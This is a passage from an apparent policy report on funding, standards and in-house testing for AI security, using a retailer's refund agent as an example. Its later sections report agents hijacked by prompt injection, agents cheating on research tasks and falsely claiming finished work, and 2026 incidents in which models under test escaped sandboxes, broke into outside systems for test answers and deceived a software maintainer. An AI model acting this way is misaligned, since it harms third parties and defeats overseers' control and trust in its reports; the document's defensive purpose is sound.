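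Proofs can also expose a whole class of flaws at once. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any team of two or more agents with access to untrusted text can fail in the way shown by the demonstration with Julie and the job applicants, even if each agent is secure by itself. A company that buys three secure agents from three suppliers therefore can't assume that the combination is secure.

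Labour has always been the main cost, because few engineers could write proofs and each proof took a long time. AI is changing this quickly, since it can write the software and the proof together. A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so engineers don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, but they do need to check that it proved the right statement. The experts' low cost-effectiveness score for this field may therefore already be out of date.

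### Who will pay

Companies pay for research that helps sell their products or prevents their own losses. Anthropic didn't need a grant to cut the success rate of attacks on its models, and a cloud company can charge banks extra for confidential computing. A foundation that funds such work may replace money the company would have spent.

Companies have little incentive to publish incident data. A retailer that explains how its refund agent was tricked helps its competitors avoid the same mistake and makes itself look careless, so its lawyers will usually advise against publishing. A shared database needs an outside body to collect reports, protect the companies' identities and keep the records up to date for years. The resource hub, common terminology and research on whether audits find weaknesses also need outside money, because they are public goods.

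Governments have to fund or carry out the work that depends on their powers. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could use private money to protect their model weights against moderately skilled attackers in about a year, and against highly skilled ones in two to three years. Protection against the best-funded states would also need secret intelligence and secure sites that companies can't provide.

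No reliable total exists for what foundations and governments spend on AI security research. The largest promise came from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, which committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health and what it calls AI resilience. AI resilience includes technical ways of protecting society from AI's risks, much as the cybersecurity industry protects internet users. The announcement gave no deadline and didn't divide the money between the two causes, so the share for security is unknown. A tenth would be $2.5 billion, close to what Gartner expects companies worldwide to spend in 2026 on products that secure AI.

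Other programmes are far smaller, and most cover AI safety in general. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, began with £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to £27 million by February 2026 with contributions from OpenAI and others. Another British agency, ARIA, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aims to give mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million.

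These four add up to about $165 million over several years, less than the estimated $220 million or so of computing power that Anthropic alone used for safety work in one quarter. Outside funders can't match the developers' scale, so they have most influence where the developers have no reason to spend. A few million dollars would pay for much of an incident database but add little to a developer's training budget.

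### Near-term or long-term work

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it would concentrate on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explained that fully describing how a model works had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text was going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in the systems that monitor its models. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

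Rapid progress in AI makes it reasonable for a developer to favor near-term security research. A method that takes five years to develop may be ready only after companies have built very different models, or after the period of greatest danger. Researchers can also test near-term work sooner, so they find out earlier if they are wrong. And if AI can soon do much of the research itself, some long projects will be cheaper to do later.

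But if every developer reasons this way, nobody prepares for problems that near-term methods can't solve. A sealed device for model weights may need four years of work before it protects anything, and extra money in the fourth year can't make up for a late start. Chip design, construction of secure buildings and negotiations between governments will probably speed up less than software development when AI does more of the work. A foundation that expects AI to advance quickly should therefore put its long-term money into slow physical and institutional projects, and be warier of long software projects that AI agents might be able to finish in a week by two years from now.

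A project's length is also a poor predictor of whether anybody will pay for it. An incident database could be useful within months but find no commercial sponsor, while chipmakers fund some research that takes a decade. An outside funder can reasonably support both short and long projects if it sets early targets for the long ones. For the sealed device, a first target might be a prototype that survives a month of attacks by an independent laboratory.

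### Human researchers or AI agents

An experiment Anthropic ran in spring 2026 shows how cheap some research has become. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Two human researchers spent seven days on the best earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. Nine Claude agents then worked for five days, shared their findings and closed 97% of it. The experiment cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

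The success didn't fully carry over. The agents' best method scored 47% on coding tasks, about twice the human result but far below 97%. It made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it in training one of its commercial models. Some agents also tried to cheat, for instance by finding the right answers without using the weak model, and people had to notice this and discard the results.

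In a second, broader experiment, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set agents to work on ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, each fault already had a measure, so an agent could try something, read the score and try again. Much of the difficulty in safety research is finding a measure that stays meaningful after a clever system has tried to game it.

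Agents do much worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In the TASTE test, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In a rerun in November, newer models did no better than chance. The experts may be wrong about some proposals, but a funder who let these models pick projects would get results close to those of choosing at random.

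Agents are much better suited to security research when its results can be checked automatically. A test can show whether a prompt injection triggered a forbidden action, and a proof checker can accept or reject a proof, so an agent can make thousands of attempts at either task and learn from each. There is no such check for deciding which permissions an office assistant should have or for persuading rival companies to share incident reports.

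A foundation with $1 million for prompt-injection research might once have hired four people for a year. It could now hire two, give them $300,000 for agents and computing, and keep the rest for outside experts who try to break what the agents produce. At $22 an hour, $300,000 buys more than 13,000 hours of agents' work. Two people couldn't review all of it, so they would have to spend most of their time choosing problems, designing tests that are hard to cheat, and checking the few results that matter.

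## Adopting AI standards and helping to write them

A retailer with one AI agent handling refunds will rarely pay for research, but it can adopt a standard based on research by others. Standards documents are free or cost a few hundred dollars each. Staff time costs far more, about $50,000 a year in the example below. AI standards so far mostly describe how a company should organise its work, and few set a minimum level of performance for the system. A company can therefore comply with one and still run an agent that is easy to trick.

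### From proposal to publication

Formal standards come from committees of national standards bodies. ISO and IEC, which write international standards for most of industry, share a subcommittee on AI called SC 42. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee called JTC 21. Countries vote on the drafts through their national bodies, such as BSI in the UK and DIN in Germany. A company can join its national body, usually for a fee, and then ask to send an expert to the working groups that write the drafts.

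Work on a standard begins once someone proposes it and enough national bodies support the idea and offer experts. A working group writes a draft and revises it as committee members comment. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can object to a clause or suggest a better one. At ISO, a draft passes this stage if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A final vote on the corrected text usually follows. ISO members review each published standard at least every five years and decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw it.

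The first European standard for the EU's AI Act took more than three years. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced in October 2025 that the enquiry on the quality management draft would open within weeks. The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, 41 months after the Commission's request.

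To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC introduced an exceptional measure in 2025 that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry. The committee then deals with the enquiry's comments in the next version. This saves months, but a company that spots a bad requirement may have to comply with it until the revision. The quality management standard still went through a final vote.

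### How a voluntary document gains force

A company can ignore most standards until a law, a customer or an insurer refers to them. The AI Act refers to harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. Commission staff review each finished standard, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman. If they are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can choose another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough. National governments and the European Parliament can still object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

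American laws tend to treat compliance with standards as a defence. For example, a Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if it otherwise substantially follows guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Contracts can take effect faster than laws. A retailer can require its AI supplier to follow a named standard and end the contract if the supplier stops following it. A government can set the same condition for every bidder in a tender, and an insurer can ask for a certificate before it covers losses caused by an AI agent. Each of them needs to name the exact document and version, because "complies with recognised AI standards" doesn't specify which requirements apply.

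### Four kinds of standard

| Kind | What it specifies | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | How an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk and keeps records | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) |
| Technical security | Protections for the system itself | ETSI EN 304 223 (published around the start of 2026) |
| Test method | How to measure a property so that different testers get comparable results | ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks |
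| Terminology | What the words mean | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) |

Under a management standard, the retailer would record that the refund agent exists, name somebody responsible for it and decide how much risk to accept. A technical security standard would cover the agent's permissions and how it handles emails from strangers. A terminology standard could settle whether "AI system" in the supplier's contract includes the filter that sorts the emails first.

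Test methods are the weakest part of the set for this purpose. Robustness in ISO/IEC 24029 means whether a neural network keeps working when its input changes, which is a different question from how often a fraudster can hijack an agent. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists a broader ISO/IEC series on testing AI and a standard on what an AI incident report should contain as still in development in July 2026. A common report format would help anyone building the shared incident database that Gekker and colleagues ranked highly.

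### ISO/IEC 42001 and its limits in Europe

SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) put those figures at 31 and 35. The best-known SC 42 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to organisations that provide or use AI systems. It requires an AI policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation must state which it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

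A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and the Commission found the standard unsuitable for covering that requirement. The two texts have different aims and mean different things by "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage the risks to its objectives well and still reject qualified job applicants because of their age.

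Buyers could easily miss this, because Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The "EN" marks a European standard, but EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU law connected with the standard. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that the text is technically unchanged from 2023 and offers refunds to people who bought it by mistake.

### The delayed European standards

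EN 18286, the quality management standard that took 41 months, is the one that satisfies Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. It is meant for providers of AI systems, especially high-risk ones. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from 2 December, still calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act.

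The other standards are running late. The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage eight months after its due date (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*), and the draft on logging (the records a system keeps of what it does) reached it fifteen months after its due date (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). CEN members received the risk management draft in the same month (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

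| Standard | Reached enquiry | Forecast or actual publication |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Late 2025 | July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |

The EU has postponed the legal duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because standards were late and partly because progress in setting up national authorities was slow. As The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the duties for systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts has until 2 August 2028.

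The new dates will not move if the standards are late again. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If CEN-CENELEC publishes the logging standard on time and the Commission takes as long to cite it, companies will have the approved version around the start of September 2027. They will then have three months to change their systems before the duties begin. A supplier of hiring software would be wise to build to the draft now and budget for corrections.

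The retailer's refund agent falls outside the high-risk rules because customer service is not one of the listed areas. Since 2 August 2026, however, the retailer has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If it also buys software to rank job applicants, the supplier will need the quality management system, and the retailer can ask whether the supplier follows EN 18286.

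### ETSI, NIST and private standards

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, lets companies join directly. The Commission left it out of the request for AI Act standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had too much influence there (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Bias baked in*, 2025). ETSI still wrote a security standard, EN 304 223, which sets out 13 principles covering a system from design to the end of its life and is free to download. It is the most useful starting point for the refund agent, though following it gives a company no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

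NIST writes voluntary guidance and does not certify anyone. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is free and covers much of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft that fits AI into its Cybersecurity Framework, which many companies already use. The draft treats securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI as three separate tasks. Most of the budget surveys did not separate them. CAISI leads NIST's newer work on standards for agents.

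Private groups move faster. OWASP, a volunteer security organisation, publishes free lists of the main risks to language-model applications and to agents. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, released AIUC-1, a standard specifically for them. The standard requires outside testers to attack agents repeatedly, and the company updates it every quarter. An insurer has a good reason to find out which protections prevent losses, because it pays when they fail. But the company also gains when more customers decide they need its certificate, and no national bodies vote on the text.

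### Choosing a standard and deciding whether to certify

A company should start with the standard that addresses what is most likely to go wrong. If it doesn't know which AI tools its staff use, a management standard will help more than a technical one. The retailer already knows about its agent and worries about hijacked refunds, so it should begin with the ETSI standard and OWASP's list. A supplier that plans to sell hiring software in the EU needs EN 18286. Companies that use several standards together should check for conflicts. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that even ISO/IEC standards built on the same template can conflict, because different committees write their controls at different times.

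A company that has adopted a management standard can declare that it complies, or pay an accredited certifier to check. The credibility of a self-declaration depends on the company's reputation and the evidence it is willing to show. Certification normally lasts three years, with a full audit at the start and a smaller one in each of the next two years. The law rarely requires a company to use an outside certifier. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the AI Act lets most providers assess themselves, even for high-risk systems.

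The budget below is for a hypothetical retailer with $1 billion in annual sales, an AI agent that handles refunds and two smaller AI tools. ISO/IEC 42001 costs 225 Swiss francs (ISO, 2023). The budget assumes that three related standards each cost the same, that a franc is worth $1.25, that a day of staff time costs $800, and that a certifier charges $2,000 a day. The numbers of days are also assumptions.

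| Item | First year | Next two years together | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ISO/IEC standards | $1,100 | $0 | 225 francs each |
| ETSI and NIST documents | $0 | $0 | Free |
| List of AI tools, risk assessment, procedures | $56,000 | $32,000 | 70 days, then 20 a year |
| Technical changes and tests | $32,000 | $32,000 | 40 days, then 20 a year |
| Total with self-declaration | $89,100 | $64,000 | |
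| Certifier's audits | $20,000 | $16,000 | 10 days, then 4 a year |
| Staff time for audits | $12,000 | $8,000 | 15 days, then 5 a year |
| Extra cost of certification | $32,000 | $24,000 | |
| Extra cost of a committee seat | $42,000 | $84,000 | Each year: 40 days, $5,000 in fees, $5,000 in travel |

Adopting the standards costs about $153,000 over three years, or $51,000 a year. That is a serious commitment for an average retailer of this size, which might spend $26,000 or $86,000 a year on products to secure AI, according to the earlier estimate. Only $64,000 of the $153,000 pays for the technical changes and tests that directly stop fraudsters. A retailer that can't afford everything should do those first and keep the paperwork short.

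Certification adds $56,000 over the three years, or about $19,000 a year, and this retailer gains little from it because shoppers don't ask to see certificates. The company that sells refund agents to 50 retailers could gain more. If each customer sends a security questionnaire every year and each questionnaire takes two days to answer, the supplier spends $80,000 a year answering them. A certificate that cut that work by a quarter would save $20,000 a year, slightly more than certification costs.

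### Whether to send someone to a committee

A committee seat costs more than twice as much as certification in this budget, and the return depends mostly on the size of the company. Suppose a draft contains a clumsy requirement that would cost $50,000 for every affected product, and an expert on the committee has a 5% chance of getting it removed. The seat is then worth $50,000 to a developer with 20 products, more than its annual cost of $42,000, but only $2,500 to a retailer with one product. If each company decides this way, the committee will fill up with large companies, even if none of them intends to dominate it.

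Smaller organisations have cheaper options. Five days of commenting during a public enquiry would cost the retailer $4,000. Ten retailers could share one delegate for $4,200 a year each. A seat on a national committee can also cover more than one set of standards. Luxembourg's committee, for example, gives its 28 delegates access to the work of both JTC 21 and SC 42.

The price of the standards is a smaller barrier, though it adds up for anyone who needs to follow the whole field. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) reports that buying the 14 AI standards ISO had produced by the summer of 2022 cost about $2,500. At the same average price, the 44 standards from SC 42 would cost nearly $8,000. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires free access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. This helps readers but leaves standards bodies with less to sell, and they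 rely on sales to fund their work.

### Who takes part and who pays

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other sites and found 143 people who claimed to be involved. Of these, 55% worked for corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

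However, a March 2025 survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts, according to the Commission. A few months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

Both counts probably rely on biased samples. People who advertise committee work on LinkedIn are likely to have something to sell, and those who answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness are likely to care about the subject. "Independent" could also include a self-employed consultant with corporate clients. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the committee's size as more than 300 experts, so the campaigners identified fewer than half. If none of the others worked for companies or consultancies, the 78 who did would make up about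 a quarter of the committee. The true share is very likely higher, but outsiders can't tell whether it is above or below half, because the Commission has no official figures and the committee's online membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of who does the work. Most experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) described barriers, including the time required, that effectively kept civil society out. An employee whose job is to follow the committee can attend every drafting call, but a volunteer from a charity may manage one in five.

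Employers pay for most of this work. The EU pays for some of the rest by funding four organisations that represent groups with less money. Each year it gives an average of €1.37 million to ANEC for consumers, €833,000 to ECOS for the environment, €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total of about €4.2 million covers policy work and publicity as well as standards of all kinds, from toys to lifts. At roughly the cost per seat in the budget above, it would pay for about a hundred seats across all of European industry.

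The EU also funds individual experts through StandICT.eu, whose *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor for EN 18286. A modest grant can therefore put someone in a central position. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* recommends that standards work count towards research tax credits. Neither the US nor Australia has made clear that it does. A tax credit mainly helps companies that pay tax, so universities and charities would still need grants.

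### Do large companies steer the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large companies have too much influence over European AI standards. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, so its employees can appear in several delegations. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions in a meeting: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Companies that already have an internal policy on a subject can offer it as the first draft, and everyone else has to argue for changes. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

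The Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical specifications requires people who have built such systems, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude every company that provides AI. It also points out that industry doesn't hold all the important positions. Small Business Standards runs the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness.

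The argument from expertise is right about who should help write standards, but it is weaker than it sounds. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found that most members of SC 42 lacked deep technical knowledge of AI compared with staff at government AI safety institutes, because they came from general standards organisations. Working for a large technology company is therefore a poor guide to whether someone understands how models fail. People who attack AI systems for a living would add knowledge that the companies' standards departments and most charities lack.

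The need for industry experts also doesn't justify hiding their employers. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing, without consent, who else took part or whom they work for. If each comment on a draft named its author's employer, and consultants had to name their clients, the committee could keep the expertise and still notice when seven comments came from one company. The European Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

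### How standards fail

Vague requirements are the most common problem. The AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" and leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. If the standard then requires the company to define acceptable risk for itself, the company still doesn't know what the Act requires. When the Commission reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, one of its main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Its checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that other people can reproduce. An example that would meet both criteria is "in 1,000 attempts using the listed attacks, the agent shall make no payment to a new account".

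Standards committees often have an incentive to be vague, because members who disagree about a numerical limit can usually agree on an adjective such as "appropriate". Some disagreements are about values, such as how much unfairness to allow in a hiring tool, and engineers have no special authority to settle those. Lawmakers could help by setting the limits themselves and asking committees only how to measure compliance.

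A standard can also specify a process without guaranteeing the outcome. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to specify processes, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". A company can follow every step for finding bias in its data and still sell a biased system. Similarly, the retailer could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with an agent built on the weakest model in the hijacking competition, against which 8.5% of attacks succeeded. The auditor would check that the retailer had assessed the risk, chosen its controls and kept records, and the retailer could have done all of that. A buyer interested in performance should ask for the test results along with the certificate.

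The slowest way for a standard to fail is by going out of date. A fixed list of attacks starts to age as soon as a committee agrees on it, because attackers can read it too. ISO's five-year review cycle is much better suited to stable subjects, such as the dimensions of shipping containers, than to prompt injection. But if requirements change every quarter, as they can with AIUC-1, companies have to keep rechecking their systems and outsiders have less time to object to a bad change.

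Committees can avoid much of this by separating the parts of a standard that last from the parts that go out of date quickly. The rule that a refund agent must not send money to a new account will probably still make sense in ten years, so it belongs in the standard. Specialists could keep the attacks used to test that rule in a separate collection and update it every month, and the standard could require testing against the latest version. The retailer can write the same arrangement into its supplier's contract today, for example by requiring tests against attacks published in the previous 90 days, though someone has to collect those attacks and run them.

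## Building an in-house testing programme

The retailer's own staff can collect new attacks and run them against the refund agent. For one agent with one job, this might cost about $25,000 in the first year, mostly for staff time. A frontier developer can spend more than that on running one set of long tasks once. Both follow the same steps. The team decides who could cause what harm, writes tests for it, builds a safe place to run them, tries hard to make the system fail, grades the results and compares them with a limit chosen in advance. Then it fixes what failed and tests again.

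Official guidance covers only parts of in-house testing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, published its own best practices but left out red-teaming and tests of agents. It noted that agent tests raise extra problems, such as unreliable behaviour and the design of the sandbox that isolates the agent.

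### Who could cause harm, and how

The team starts by listing the people who could cause harm through the system, what access they have and what would happen if they succeeded. The retailer's list might begin like this:

| Source of harm | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Emails with hidden instructions or false claims | Refund to the wrong account |
| Nosy customer | Questions about somebody else's order | Leaked personal data |
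| Dishonest employee | Changes to the agent's instructions | Refunds to friends |
| The agent itself | A shortcut to closing complaints | Refunds that nobody is owed |

The last row is easy to forget. TechTarget asked in August whether companies need to test only that an agent completes its task, or also what it might do along the way. An agent told to reduce open complaints could do so by refunding everyone who complained.

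A fraud investigator and a customer service manager could draw up the retailer's list of threats in two days for $3,200. A frontier developer needs a longer list and rarer experts, such as biologists who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The list is probably flawed if every threat on it matches a test the team already has.

### Turning threats into tests

Each test needs a starting situation, a task, an attack and a definition of failure that software can check. For the retailer, the order database might show that a parcel arrived on time. The task might be to answer the morning's emails, and the attack might be an instruction hidden in one of them. The agent fails if it sends any money anywhere except the original card.

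The test set also needs honest complaints about late parcels, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every attack test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of a well-known customer-service benchmark.

Public tests are free and make it easy to compare suppliers, but a developer may have trained its model on them, and attackers can read them too. Private tests take staff time and lose their value if they leak. The retailer could use public attacks to choose a supplier, then write 100 or so private emails based on real complaints, with the names changed. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST launched a programme in July that tests models on data they haven't seen, but it starts with models that interpret images, so it won't help with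 refunds yet.

Somebody must also check that each task has a legitimate solution. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) accepted a task only if a reference solution earned full marks on it. Skipping this check wastes money, and the incidents of 2026 suggest it can also be dangerous.

### Building the environment

The retailer can copy its email, order and refund software into a sandbox with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. This might take six days if the software already has a test version. The sandbox should connect to nothing outside except the model, and the team should store the logs where the agent can't change them. The logs should record everything the agent read and did, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools, so that the team can reproduce a failure.

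Some tests need internet access. In *BixBench3* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks, an agent had to submit the address and a reason to a gatekeeper before it could open a web page. This check slows the agent but leaves a record of each request. Runs also stopped after 24 hours or 5,000 messages.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a checklist for organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Before a series of tests, they should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable. They should verify the sandbox's settings before every evaluation, tell the model what it is allowed to access, and run a monitor that can stop the test. Anthropic wants the limits phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as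 a claim that there is no internet. Such a claim may be false, and a model that believes it may mistake the real internet for part of the exercise.

Unexpected network traffic is the clearest sign that an environment has failed, and it should stop the test at once.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, models under test at several organisations broke into or tried to attack real systems. The most serious case was in July, when models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for answers to the test.

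OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Training had also reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. One team had seen agents in training reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI already had software to monitor models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

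Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports another OpenAI case from that month, in which the company paused an unreleased model after it escaped from a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Anthropic's four cases began with a simpler mistake. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. The tests in all four cases were built by one partner, Irregular, which also co-wrote the research agenda by Gekker and colleagues.

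Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had also pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to see what the models could do under realistic conditions. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm.

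AISI attributed the behaviour to the agents' persistence on a hard task, errors in some task descriptions, open internet access and the lack of instructions against using it this way. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. A monitor built for the test could have detected the activity sooner.

### What prevention would have cost

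None of the three organisations has published the cost of the isolation and monitoring that would have prevented its incident. The isolation would have cost almost nothing in Anthropic's cases, because a script can check in seconds whether a sandbox can reach the internet.

Live monitoring costs more, because a second model has to read what the first one does. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 words to its history. If it rereads the whole history at every step, it reads about 5 million words. A monitor that reads each new step along with the nine before it reads slightly less than 1 million. If both use the same model at the same price, monitoring adds about a fifth to the reading cost, or $8,000 to a $40,000 series of tests. A cheaper monitor would add less. (Discounts for rereading the same text would make the agent cheaper and the monitor's share larger.)

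OpenAI's isolation problem was harder. It had tested its sandbox, but the agents found unknown flaws in software the sandbox relied on. Preventing that takes separate, hardened systems and months of engineering. As an indication of scale, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security work in spring 2026, before the incidents came to light. If each costs $500,000 a year, three months of their time comes to about $19 million. Anthropic says the effort still missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

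The pauses that followed were also expensive. OpenAI paused part of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's computing bill was about $60 million a day in the second quarter. Leaving a tenth of that capacity idle for three days would cost as much as the 150 engineers cost over three months.

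### Drawing out what the system can do

A good result means little if the testers stopped trying early. In CAISI's hijacking exercise, attacks written for the model being tested worked far more often than known attacks. Testers can also give a model better tools, more time and more attempts, or switch off its safeguards.

Testing a model without safeguards shows what could happen if they failed, and testing it with them shows how it will behave for users. A team that runs only one of these tests may badly misjudge the other version, because the results can differ greatly. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in testing could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

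Spending more on a test doesn't always reveal more ability. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40% of tasks right, while another scored 42% for $171. Time limits have a more predictable effect. Li and colleagues gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 long computer tasks. Stopping after one hour would have saved 82% of the cost but missed 42% of the successes, and one model would have ranked 13th instead of eighth. The shorter limit might be acceptable when comparing products, but it could hide a dangerous ability in a safety test.

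The refund agent needs only about a minute per email, so the retailer should spend extra money on a skilled attacker. If scores are still rising when the test ends, or a newcomer beats the team's best attack in an afternoon, the team hasn't yet found what the system can do.

### Grading the results

Software should grade any outcome that records can show, such as payments in the test ledger, because agents' reports of their own work are unreliable. In tests by Li and colleagues, 92% of agents' claims to have finished a task came from runs that never passed.

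Some results take judgement to grade, such as whether a reply revealed too much about a customer. An AI grader is cheap, but prices vary widely. For PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce research papers, grading costs $66 a paper with a small model and about $830 with a stronger one. A sensible compromise is to grade everything with the small model and have people check a random sample of both passes and failures.

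An agent may also pass a test by accident. On two agent benchmarks, errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs. If the refund agent crashes before it opens the hostile email, no money moves and the trial looks like a pass. The retailer should count only trials in which the agent read the attack.

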